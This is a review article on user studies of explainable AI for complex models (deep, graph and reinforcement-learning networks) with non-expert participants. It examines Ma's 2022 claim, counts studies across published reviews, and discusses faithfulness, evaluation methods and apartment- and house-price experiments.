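# Explaining deep, graph and reinforcement-learning models to non-experts: what user studies have and have not tested

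## Models, explanations, users and tests

Explainable AI (XAI) research develops methods for letting people understand what an AI model does and why. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed XAI studies with human participants and found that most used simple models, whose whole calculation a person can read. Ma classed deep neural networks, convolutional networks, graph networks and reinforcement-learning systems as complex models, and found that studies of complex models with non-expert users were still lacking.

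In the May 2022 survey, Ma wrote that a simplified explanation of a complex model may misdescribe it, while a full explanation may require more expertise than ordinary people have. How serious each problem is depends on the model.

### Four models and what there is to explain

A bank's loan score can come from a linear model, which multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

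score = 20 + 1.5 × income in thousands − 8 × missed payments

and that the bank lends at 50 or above. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and three missed payments scores 20 + 45 − 24 = 41 and gets no loan. The weights are all there is to explain, and anyone who can do the sum can check the decision. A small decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions, is about as easy to read. Researchers also call such models white-box.

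A deep neural network (DNN) also multiplies and adds, but through many layers, each feeding the next, with far too many weights for anyone to read. One common type, the convolutional neural network (CNN), applies the same small learned filters across an image, and a typical use is identifying a bird from a photo. Merlin, a phone app that does this with computer vision, had over a million downloads when Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 of its users for *Help Me Help the AI*. A list of the weights would be useless to these users, but they could use an indication of which regions of the photo affected the identification, such as the bird's wing or the branch it was sitting on.

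Graph neural networks (GNNs) work on items and the links between them. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* (2020) describes one that the payment company Alipay has used to detect malicious accounts. Its graph links accounts to devices. Each item starts with a list of numbers that describes it, and each layer of the network updates that list by mixing in the lists of the item's neighbours. After two layers, an account's score depends on other accounts that used the same phone. This suits fraud detection because organised fraudsters share devices. *Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning* (2020) compares a device-sharing graph with graphs of transactions and friendships, and chooses the device-sharing graph. Part of the reason an account is flagged therefore lies outside the account, so an explanation to its owner has to point to links and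 neighbours, and those neighbours may be other customers whose details the company cannot reveal.

A reinforcement-learning (RL) agent learns from rewards which sequence of actions earns the most reward. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a small strategy game in which the agent must attack one quarter of the map each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for damage to itself or its allies. In each situation *s*, the agent computes Q(*s*, *a*) for every action *a*, an estimate of the total reward to come, and takes the action with the highest value. Later rewards count for less. The game's discount factor is 0.9, so 100 points three moves ahead are worth 0.9³ × 100, or about 73, now. A move that looks like a blunder can therefore be the first step towards a later gain, and a picture of the current board will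 not show why the agent made it.

Ma's categories overlap. CNNs and GNNs are usually deep networks, and Anderson and colleagues' RL agent used neural networks to compute its estimates. Researchers studying an RL agent can therefore face the difficulties of explaining image models as well as those specific to RL.

### Forms of explanation

Most explanations of complex models are post-hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after training. They can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model's overall behaviour.

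Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. In the loan example, income contributed +45 and missed payments −24, and no special method is needed to find these values. Ma found that LIME and SHAP are widely used for complex models. LIME varies one input slightly many times, records how the output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. SHAP averages the difference a feature makes over combinations of the other features. When the input is an image, the result is often a saliency map or heatmap, which marks the parts that supposedly mattered most. Anderson and colleagues made their maps by changing one object in the game at a time (removing a tank, turning a friend into an enemy), running the network again, and brightening the object in proportion to the change in output. Brightness on such a map shows how sensitive the output is to a particular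 change, so a viewer who takes it for the agent's intention is reading too much into it.

Other methods explain a prediction by showing examples. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) used a CNN that classifies handwritten digits and showed three training images from the predicted class with each prediction. If the new digit resembles none of the three, the viewer has reason to suspect a mistake.

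A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have to change for the output to change. The refused applicant above would have reached 50 with an income of 36,000. Two fewer missed payments would also have been enough, but knowing this doesn't help someone who cannot undo them.

Concept explanations use properties that people have names for, such as the colour of a bill, and prototype explanations match parts of a photo with typical parts of a species. Kim and colleagues showed Merlin users both kinds, along with heatmaps and examples. All four kinds were mock-ups because the researchers had no access to the app's models. The interviews can therefore show what people want from an explanation, but not whether a real explanation of Merlin would have informed them correctly.

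A surrogate model is a simple model, often a decision tree, that imitates the complex one. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two agree, so a surrogate with 95% fidelity disagrees with the original in one case out of twenty. Reward bars are a form of explanation specific to RL. If the designers sort rewards into types, the agent can learn a separate estimate for each type *c*, and these add up to the total, Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ Q_c(*s*, *a*). Anderson and colleagues used six types, including damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones, and drew a bar for each.

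Text can convey any of these explanations. A language model can also be asked to justify its own answer, but the justification may have no connection to the calculation that produced the answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it, because the judge would weigh reasons the model never used.

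People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers rely on computational checks instead. They erase the words or pixels that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes, or they compare the explanations for two nearly identical inputs. Each check rests on its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable for any approximation, so they recommend assessing how faithful an explanation is and whether that is enough for the given task and kind of input.

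*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work reporting that saliency maps often look much the same whether or not the model has learned anything, and that end users credit highlighted regions with effects they do not have. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current language models lean towards plausibility when they explain themselves, and suggests training on human preferences as a possible cause. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how to validate faithfulness remains an open question because different checks can lead to different verdicts across tasks and models.

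### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert user, or lay user, has no training in machine learning or in the field where the model is used. Domain experts, such as doctors or chemists, know that field but not necessarily machine learning. Machine-learning practitioners build or study models. A person can know a lot about one subject and little about the other. The eight physicians in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) rated their experience of diagnosing epileptic seizures at 4 out of 5 on average, and their experience of AI at 1.71. Kim and colleagues sorted their 20 Merlin users by both kinds of knowledge. Only three were low on both, while two knew a great deal about AI and little about birds.

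Published studies use "non-expert" far more loosely than this. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) treated expertise as familiarity with the material and showed 96 participants either familiar digits or digits in Kannada, a script of southern India. Their 2025 study recruited 98 native English speakers to judge Kannada digits, and its reported recruitment criteria did not exclude machine-learning engineers.

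Anderson and colleagues excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, yet 63 of their 124 participants studied engineering and 97 had at least ten hours' experience with the type of game they were shown. The 31 non-experts in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) were students at the same university. Lincroft and colleagues use "non-experts" to mean people without a background in machine-learning research, whereas the lay users in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) lack expertise in the questions that the language model answers. Knowledge of AI varies even within a sample from the general public. Of the 316 people in the credit-application study in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), 60 reported no or negligible knowledge of AI and 91 reported moderate or extensive knowledge.

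Research on GNN explanations tends to leave out lay users. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) names AI experts and domain experts as the primary users, which excludes people such as the owner of a flagged account. The user study of *GraphXAIN* (2024), a method that turns GNN explanations into written narratives, had 20 participants, all of them machine-learning or data-science researchers and practitioners.

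These differences matter because people use the same explanation differently depending on what they know. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), non-specialists relied solely on explanations to understand the model's output, and these were mostly insufficient, while experts compared the explanations with what they already knew. A result from one group may not hold for the other. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, ask researchers to report participants' knowledge of the domain, AI and data analysis, and to support self-ratings with facts such as education or years in a job. Most disagreements over the word "non-expert" would be easier to resolve if studies did this.

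### Levels of evaluation and what studies measure

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users work with the explanation on all or part of the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the system's help. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, and the participants can be lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than specialists. Functionally grounded evaluation has no participants and uses a computed score, such as how few features an explanation uses, as a proxy for quality. This makes most sense once human experiments have validated the type of model or explanation.

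In this scheme, lay people serve mainly as affordable substitutes for the intended users. But a refused borrower or a birdwatcher with a phone is an intended user, so an experiment that gave such people explanations of decisions they actually face would belong to the application-grounded level.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorts the outcomes measured in 97 papers into understanding, trust, usability and the joint performance of person and AI. Measuring objective understanding requires a test with right answers. The best-known is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a given input, even if that output is wrong. The loan model can illustrate several related tests.

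| Test | The participant's task | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output | Will an income of 40,000 with one missed payment get the loan? |
| Counterfactual simulation | Change the input to reach a given output | What income would turn this refusal into an approval? |
| Marginal effects | Predict the direction of a change | Does another missed payment lower the score? |
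| Feature importance | Pick out the inputs the model uses | Does the applicant's age count? |
| Failure prediction | Predict when the model is wrong | Which refused applicants would have repaid? |

Rong and colleagues cite a warning from the researcher Zachary Lipton that forward simulation is a reasonable measure only if the model is simple enough for a person to grasp, and that other models call for easier tasks. No one can run a GNN over Alipay's accounts in their head, for example, so the experimenter has to ask an easier question, and a correct answer to that is weaker evidence of understanding.

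Self-reported understanding is easier to collect. Participants rate a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Rong and colleagues note that such ratings often disagree with people's actual comprehension, so a study that collects only ratings does not test objective understanding.

Trust can mean a questionnaire answer or the rate at which people follow the model. Neither measures appropriate reliance, which is following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In Ford and Keane's 2025 test, the CNN was right on 18 of the 36 digits, so a participant who accepted every prediction would show perfect agreement but be correct half the time.

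Task performance, such as the share of correct decisions a person makes with the AI's help, is the measure closest to what users care about, but it cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

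## What counts of the published literature show

Ma makes the claim in a short passage on open challenges at the end of a chapter on explanation techniques. Ma writes that "most studies use simple models for interpretability" and that for complex models "there is still a lack of empirical studies for non-expert users", although methods for explaining complex models exist and developers have visual tools for debugging them. Ma adds that most experiments use a task with two possible answers, and that tasks that involve predicting a number, such as the price of an apartment, are rare. Ma also says that future studies should cover reinforcement learning.

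Ma's claim about simple models could be true and the claim about non-experts false, or the reverse. For example, if most studies used deep networks but recruited only doctors, Ma would be wrong about the models but right about non-experts. Counting studies by model type is enough to check the first claim, but checking the second also requires recording who took part.

Ma gives neither tally alongside the claim, but the chapter has a table that sorts papers by explanation technique, and the split is fairly even. Among papers that explain a single prediction by weighing the features behind it, the table lists eight that use a model's coefficients, as in the loan example, and nine that use LIME, SHAP or techniques for looking inside neural networks. One paper is in both groups. This is weak evidence either way, because LIME and SHAP also work on simple models and the table does not record which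 model each paper used.

Ma's choice of papers may also have affected the counts. The survey covers work focused on users' needs and reactions rather than new algorithms, yet user studies of deep networks often appear in papers about algorithms. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, reports that in just over half of the publications, the user study was an add-on to evaluate a technical innovation. A survey of mainly user research could easily miss some of these studies.

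The claim dates from May 2022, when the literature was growing fast. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) counts 220 papers with XAI user studies between January 2012 and July 2022. Of these, 19 date from 2019, 46 from 2020, 84 from 2021 and 60 from the first seven months of 2022. Most of the user studies Ma could have read were therefore less than eighteen months old, and a gap that existed then may since have closed.

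### Model types in general XAI research

Rong and colleagues covered much the same period as Ma, so later growth in the literature cannot explain a disagreement between them. Rong and colleagues searched five years of papers from nine conference series in human-computer interaction and machine learning, looking for one keyword related to explanation and one related to user research. They kept the 97 papers that used an explainable model or technique and assessed it with people.

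Their classification lists papers by type of model, with 17 entries for white-box models, 72 for black-box models and 16 for other systems, mostly new interfaces. Some papers have several entries, because a paper that used three types of explanation is listed three times. Counting each paper once, 56 used a black-box model and 14 used a white-box model, a ratio of four to one. Both figures include three papers that used both types of model.

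Rong and colleagues, however, use "black-box" broadly, for any model that gives no access to its parameters or is too complex to explain in terms a person can understand. This includes random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Eight of the 56 papers studied recommender systems, which may or may not contain a neural network. So the 56 papers did not all study the deep models on Ma's list.

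Still, Ma's statement that most studies use simple models does not fit this sample, and it would take a lot of reclassifying to make it fit. Leaving out the recommender systems reduces the 56 papers to 48. A random forest is not a simple model, since nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once. Even if forests were counted as simple because each tree is readable, at least 18 of the 48 papers would have to be about forests or similar models before simple models outnumbered the rest. Rong and colleagues do not report how many are, but they describe convolutional networks as common in the experiments.

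In the same review, black-box models are also the clear majority among the 25 papers that measured objective understanding, a harder test than asking for ratings. Matching the list of these papers against the review's classification of models gives 18 with a black-box model and six with a white-box model, counting two that used both in each group. This three-to-one ratio is a little lower than in the review as a whole. Seven of the 25 papers dealt with finance and only two with image classification, so many of the black-box models probably worked on tables of customer data rather than pictures.

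These counts do not show whether non-experts took part, because the classification does not sort the studies of each model type by participant. Participants varied widely between studies. One experiment that explained an image classifier with examples had 1,070 participants, probably recruited from the general public, while one medical study had fourteen professionals and another had five radiologists. In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies and found some aimed at "AI novices" and some at "data experts", but none aimed at AI experts. People without AI training are therefore not neglected in XAI research as a whole. But "AI novice" means anyone with little or no experience of machine learning, so the label can also fit a nurse who is testing a medical system.

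The finding about AI experts leaves out the GraphXAIN study, whose participants were all AI specialists. The study either appeared too late for Mangold and colleagues' review or fell outside their search. A general review can miss studies of GNN explanations in this way, and neither Mangold's breakdown by user group nor Rong's by model type would show the omission.

### Healthcare studies by model and participant

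Healthcare has the most detailed record. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024 and retrieved 13,860 records. Removing duplicates and screening left 82 user studies in which a real model made the predictions and a computational method produced the explanations. They excluded studies in which a person secretly played the part of the AI. All but two of the 82 dated from 2019 or later.

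Neural networks were the most common kind of model in the review, with 37 studies, followed by tree-based methods with 16 and linear models with nine. Most of the neural networks were CNNs, with 27 uses: seven of DenseNet, six of ResNet and 14 of other CNNs. This is unsurprising, since 27 of the 82 studies worked with images.

RL and graph-based models are far less common. Three studies used RL and four used a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links, for instance between a drug and the disease it treats. Seven studies used graph data of some kind. In the list of model types, three of these fall under knowledge graphs, two under probabilistic models, one under RL and one under neural networks. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues have no separate category for GNNs, so the neural-network study is the only clear candidate for a GNN. A knowledge-graph system could also contain a GNN, but it can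 reason over its links without one.

Of the 82 studies, 75 had participants with formal medical training, including students and residents. Only eight involved people with a personal connection to the subject, such as patients, and only three of those examined how people who had lived with a particular condition responded to the explanations.

The seven studies without medically trained participants bear most directly on Ma's claim about non-experts. The review classifies their models as two knowledge graphs, two tree-based models, one linear model, one probabilistic model and one "other". Of the three studies of people who had lived with a condition, one used a linear model and two used knowledge graphs. All 37 neural-network studies and all three RL studies included medically trained people. Some may also have included patients, but none relied on lay users alone. In healthcare, then, Ma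 is wrong about simple models but looks close to right about non-experts.

Part of this pattern comes from how Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues chose the studies. They excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge for the task, giving the example of people from outside medicine doing a breast-cancer prediction task. They also excluded systems that recommend food or general behaviour changes to people without a specific condition, where lay users would be easy to find. The review does not break down the 18 papers by model type. Including them would leave the share of neural-network studies with lay participants at zero if none used neural networks, and raise it to 18 out of 55, or about a third, if all did.

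Even the higher figure would be less encouraging than it seems, because a member of the public who judges breast-cancer predictions in an experiment is only standing in for a radiologist. Patients who want to know why a system put them in a high-risk group are asking a different question, and very few of these studies show explanations to patients.

The samples are also small. The 82 studies had 34.5 participants on average, and about half of the quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Most studies did not record what their participants knew about machine learning, so it is hard to tell how much of a clinician's response came from medical training and how much from familiarity with AI.

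### How often researchers test explanations on people at all

Reviews of user studies leave out papers that propose an explanation without testing it on people. Several researchers have estimated how common such papers are, and their estimates differ by a factor of more than eighty.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, summarise three earlier counts before giving their own. Miller and colleagues found no empirical testing in any of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on XAI. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, surveyed 300 papers from leading AI and machine-learning conferences. One in five evaluated its method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few explanations that looked sensible. Wells and Bednarz (2021), in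 *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, found no user testing in 17 of the 25 papers they reviewed on explaining RL.

Other samples give higher figures. Mangold and colleagues cite Anjomshoae's review of 62 studies, 97% of which acknowledged that users need explanations. In that review, 41% of the studies had no user evaluation, so most did test on people. Mangold and colleagues also cite Adadi's analysis of 381 papers, only 5% of which focused explicitly on evaluating XAI. The share that included user studies could be higher, since a paper can focus on a new method and still include one.

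Suh and colleagues report the lowest rate of testing with people in any large count. Working with a librarian, they searched the Scopus database for papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable, interpretable or transparent AI, or a close variant, and found 18,254. They then searched those titles and abstracts for phrases about testing with people, which left 253 papers. After excluding 16 that were off topic, they read the remaining 237 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had evaluated an explanation with people.

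The search for phrases about testing is the weak point. It requires "human", "user" or a similar word almost directly before one of a few others: "experiment", "test", "trial", "feedback", "interview", or a form of "evaluate" or "validate". It finds an abstract that mentions a "user evaluation" but misses one that reports "a user study with 98 participants", because "study" is not on the list, even though "user study" is the usual name for such work. It also misses papers that describe their experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues never read the other 18,001 papers, but all of them are counted as untested in the 0.7% figure.

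Other reviews confirm that the search missed many papers with user studies. Rong and colleagues found 97 in only nine conference series, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 82 in healthcare alone. Few papers can be in both sets, because the healthcare review contains only three from CHI and three from IUI, two of the conferences that Rong and colleagues searched. Together, the two reviews therefore found more than the 128 that Suh and colleagues found across all fields. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies for *Position*, a paper arguing that XAI cannot advance without better ones. Dividing 607 by the 18,254 papers in the Scopus search gives 3.3%, almost five times the published figure, though this is only a rough comparison because the two numbers come from different searches.

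The total of 18,254 also lowers the percentage because it includes any paper with "XAI" in its abstract, even one in which chemists use an explanation method to look for patterns in their own data and don't claim to help users. Suh and colleagues accept that such papers may not need a wider test of human understanding, but expect them to be a small minority. The choice of total greatly affects the result, since the same 128 studies are 0.7% of all the papers in the search but 54% of the 237 that the researchers read.

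Suh and colleagues note that even if their search had missed nine out of every ten tested papers, the true rate would be 7% instead of the 0.7% they found, which is still too low for testing to be normal practice. A rate of 20% would mean about 3,650 of the 18,254 papers, and no review has found close to that many. Across all the literature that mentions explainable AI, the true rate is more likely to be a few per cent than either 0.7% or 20%.

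The one-in-five figure from Nauta and colleagues is the share of papers at leading AI conferences that evaluate their explanations with users, which is a narrower measure but a more useful one for most purposes. The 2026 position paper *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* reports a survey, done with a language model, of XAI papers accepted at three of these conferences. Most proposed a method, and very few dealt with applications, evaluation or definitions. The survey did not count user tests, so its results cannot be used to update the one-in-five figure, but they give no sign that priorities have changed.

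For RL, the count by Wells and Bednarz implies that eight of 25 papers, or 32%, included user testing. That is higher than one in five, but 25 papers are too few to support a comparison. If they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 52%. The count therefore gives no reason to think that researchers neglect users more in RL than in the rest of XAI. It does show that user studies were few in absolute terms, with only eight papers by 2021 for a whole class of models.

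### What the existing studies are worth

A paper's user study may provide little evidence of whether people understood the model. According to Pičulin and colleagues, most of the user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed fall short in reproducibility, discussion of limitations, or comparison of the explanation with a baseline or placebo. They add that the studies are a poor match for real users and settings.

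The missing comparisons make it hard to tell whether explanations work. Without a baseline, such as a group that sees the model's predictions but no explanation, a good score may only mean that the task was easy. A placebo explanation, which is a text or picture that looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model, helps show whether an effect comes from the explanation's content or just from its presence. Ma describes research in which meaningless or random explanations made people think better of a system, including an experiment by Ehsan and colleagues in which meaningless numbers led both AI experts and non-experts to trust a system too much. If a study compares a saliency map only with no map, participants may prefer the map just because they like having something to look at.

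Suh and colleagues found similar faults in the 128 studies they accepted. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many did not describe the participants' expertise, education or relationship to the researchers. In some evaluations, participants only said whether they found the system explainable, yes or no, or chose between the new explanation and one with grammatical or logical errors. Many studies used college students, which Wells and Bednarz had already questioned for systems intended for specialists such as pilots or doctors. Students are a less obvious mismatch for a system aimed at the general public, but they are still younger and better educated than most of its users.

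How well Ma's claim holds therefore depends on the type of model. The table combines the counts with the few studies already described whose participants are known.

| Model type | Evidence of scarcity | Who the participants were |
|---|---|---|
| Simple models | Not scarce, but a minority: 14 papers against 56 with black-box models in the review by Rong and colleagues | In healthcare, mostly clinicians; four of the seven studies without medically trained people used a linear, tree-based or probabilistic model, some of them small enough to read |
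| Deep networks in general | Not scarce: 37 of the 82 healthcare studies | In healthcare, medically trained people in all 37 |
| CNNs | Not scarce: the commonest models in healthcare and common in general XAI experiments | Clinicians in healthcare; elsewhere also large samples that suggest the general public |
| GNNs | Scarce: one clear candidate among the seven healthcare studies with graph data, and no separate category in either review | Medically trained people in the healthcare study; machine-learning and data-science specialists in the GraphXAIN study |
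| RL agents | Scarce: three of the 82 healthcare studies; no user testing in 17 of the 25 papers that Wells and Bednarz reviewed | Medically trained people in all three healthcare studies; people without AI courses in the strategy-game study by Anderson and colleagues |

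## Experiments with simple models, and what carries over to complex ones

An experimenter can show people a complete and correct explanation of a simple model, which nobody can do for a deep network. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used this advantage in four experiments with 3,800 lay people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

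### Apartment prices with visible and hidden weights

In the first and largest experiment, 1,250 people estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, from the number of bathrooms to the distance from a school. Four of the five groups also had a linear model to help them. One version of it used only two of the facts:

price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

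The two-feature version therefore priced a two-bathroom apartment of 1,240 square feet at $1.68 million. The eight-feature version kept these numbers and added weights for the remaining six facts. Two groups had the two-feature version and two had the eight-feature version. In each pair, one group saw the weights and the other saw only the price. The fifth group had no model. For the ordinary apartments, the researchers picked cases where both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between the groups had to come from how much of the model they saw.

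Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price each time. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The gap between the guess and the prediction measures how well a person can simulate the model, while the gap between their own estimate and the prediction measures reliance.

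People who saw the two-feature model with its weights simulated it best, as the researchers had expected. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with the groups that saw no weights. The researchers had not registered this last comparison in advance, but the result was the same when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

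Being better able to predict a model's output did not change how much people relied on it. On ordinary apartments, their estimates were no closer to those of the transparent two-feature model than to those of the opaque eight-feature one, although on average they would have done better by copying either. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in the transparent model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this.

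The last two apartments tested whether people notice a bad prediction. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. One apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million. On the invented apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. On the real one, the groups with a model did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from its prediction. All of them did worse than the group without a model, which had been the least accurate on ordinary apartments.

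Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that visible weights made errors harder to catch because the numbers drew attention away from the apartment itself. In their third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before being introduced to the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved toward the model's price, as a share of the initial gap. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved half the way. Again the transparent two-feature model had no more influence than the opaque eight-feature one, but this time people who saw weights were no worse at correcting the two odd predictions.

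In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, half of the participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, participants who could see the model's weights again ended up closer to its bad price than those who could not. With the warning, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. They also no longer asked participants to guess the model's output, so people could not have been sticking to their own earlier guesses. The results fit the idea of overload, though the experiment did not measure attention directly.

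All four experiments used one kind of model, one type of decision and a handful of apartments. Details of the model may also have affected the results. People with the two-feature version knew six features of each apartment that the model did not use, and may have thought it crude. The eight-feature version had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which makes statistical sense when bedrooms have their own weight but looks like a mistake.

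### House prices with a random forest

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, gave a similar task to 236 people from Mechanical Turk, using a random forest, a model too complex to understand by reading it. They trained it on ten features of houses in a synthetic dataset based on the Dutch market, and told participants only that "the AI" had made the predictions. One group saw no explanation, a second saw SHAP scores for each feature, a third saw a counterfactual (a single set of changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000), and a fourth saw ranges of values that would lower the price by the same amount.

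In the first twenty trials, participants saw the AI's prediction and estimated the true price. The group with ranges made smaller errors than the group with no explanation, while the SHAP and single-counterfactual groups did not differ significantly from the group with no explanation. In the next twenty trials, participants had to estimate both the true price and the AI's prediction before seeing either, and the four groups did about equally well on both. In the last thirty, they chose whether to let the AI answer or to answer themselves. The group with ranges chose the AI more often than the group with no explanation when all ten features were visible, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of them.

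Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges improve understanding of the model, but their test of prediction gives reason to doubt this. In the opening trials, the AI's answer was on the screen, so people could do better by staying closer to it, without knowing how the AI worked. The trials that required people to anticipate the AI come closer to testing understanding, and none of the explanations helped there. They also call ranges superior to the other types of explanation, but they report a statistically significant difference only between ranges and no explanation, not between the types.

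Greater willingness to let the AI answer is also hard to interpret. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI was often sensible. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the extra trust was warranted. All but three participants reported a university degree, so the sample was not typical of the public.

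### Why simple models and small tables are attractive

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a 2021 survey of experiments, found that more of them used "shallow" models than deep ones. Rong and colleagues found a black-box majority, but they count random forests as black boxes, while the survey counts them as shallow, so the two findings are compatible. The survey gives practical reasons for preferring shallow models, which are easier to train and debug and can be about as accurate as deep ones when there are few features. Some shallow models, such as linear models and small decision trees, serve as their own explanations, so a disappointing result cannot be blamed on an explanation method that misdescribed the model.

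Tabular data also has named features that people already understand, such as bathrooms, whereas a CNN's input is a grid of pixels. This convenience still shapes new research. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) recruited 128 people in August 2026 to look at explanation charts for seven scenarios, five of which used tables, on subjects such as credit risk and bike rental. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) goes further and considers how understandable features are when selecting which ones the model will use. Its participants rated explanations built on only five features.

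With a simple model, researchers can also design cases that it will get wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the weights that extra bathrooms would inflate a price, so they could invent an apartment that the model would overprice. With a complex model, researchers can still collect mistakes from test data. Cau and Spano (2025) did this in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, where 288 people decided on loan applications with varying help from a random forest. The forest was right on about 83% of its test cases, but the researchers chose eight applications, three of which it got wrong, to see whether people would accept its wrong predictions. Collecting mistakes this way does not reveal why the model made them. Because the sample had a higher share of mistakes than the test data, participants who read that the AI was 83%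 accurate were using one that was right 62.5% of the time.

Loan decisions suit a short online session because each takes only a form and a click, and the answer is either right or wrong. This scoring is crude because random guessing gets about half the answers right, so one correct answer does not show whether a participant understood the model or was lucky. A price estimate gives more information because it also shows how far off the participant was.

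Publishing incentives also favour small studies. In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), which looks back on several years of work on explaining image models, a team at Oregon State University writes that computer science discourages papers that test existing methods on many people, especially if the methods fail, because such papers contain nothing new. Medicine, by contrast, publishes large drug trials that fail after smaller ones succeeded. A researcher whose paper will be judged mainly on a new algorithm has little reason to spend months on a demanding user study. The quickest way to include a user study is to use a small table of data on a familiar subject.

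Some experiments use no model. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, people believe they are dealing with an AI, but a person or a script produces its answers. For *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), researchers hired customer-support workers to play a chatbot, so that it would be good enough for the results to remain relevant as real systems improved. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, a hidden assistant played recorded answers in a robotic voice, and in one condition the answers came with a short philosophical justification. Cau and Spano mention earlier experiments on nutrition and maze-solving that also simulated the AI.

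Experimenters who script an AI's responses can set exactly how often it is right and what reasons it gives. This is a sound way to study whether people give in to an AI's opinion, but it cannot test whether an explanation helps people understand a model, because there is no model to explain.

### When prediction is more than arithmetic

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) object that the apartment results cannot be generalised, because predicting a linear model "is a matter of performing a simple multiplication". They make a similar complaint about several studies of text classifiers, which used simple models that made the experiments easier to control but may have little in common with a CNN. Their own experiment tested explanations of a CNN.

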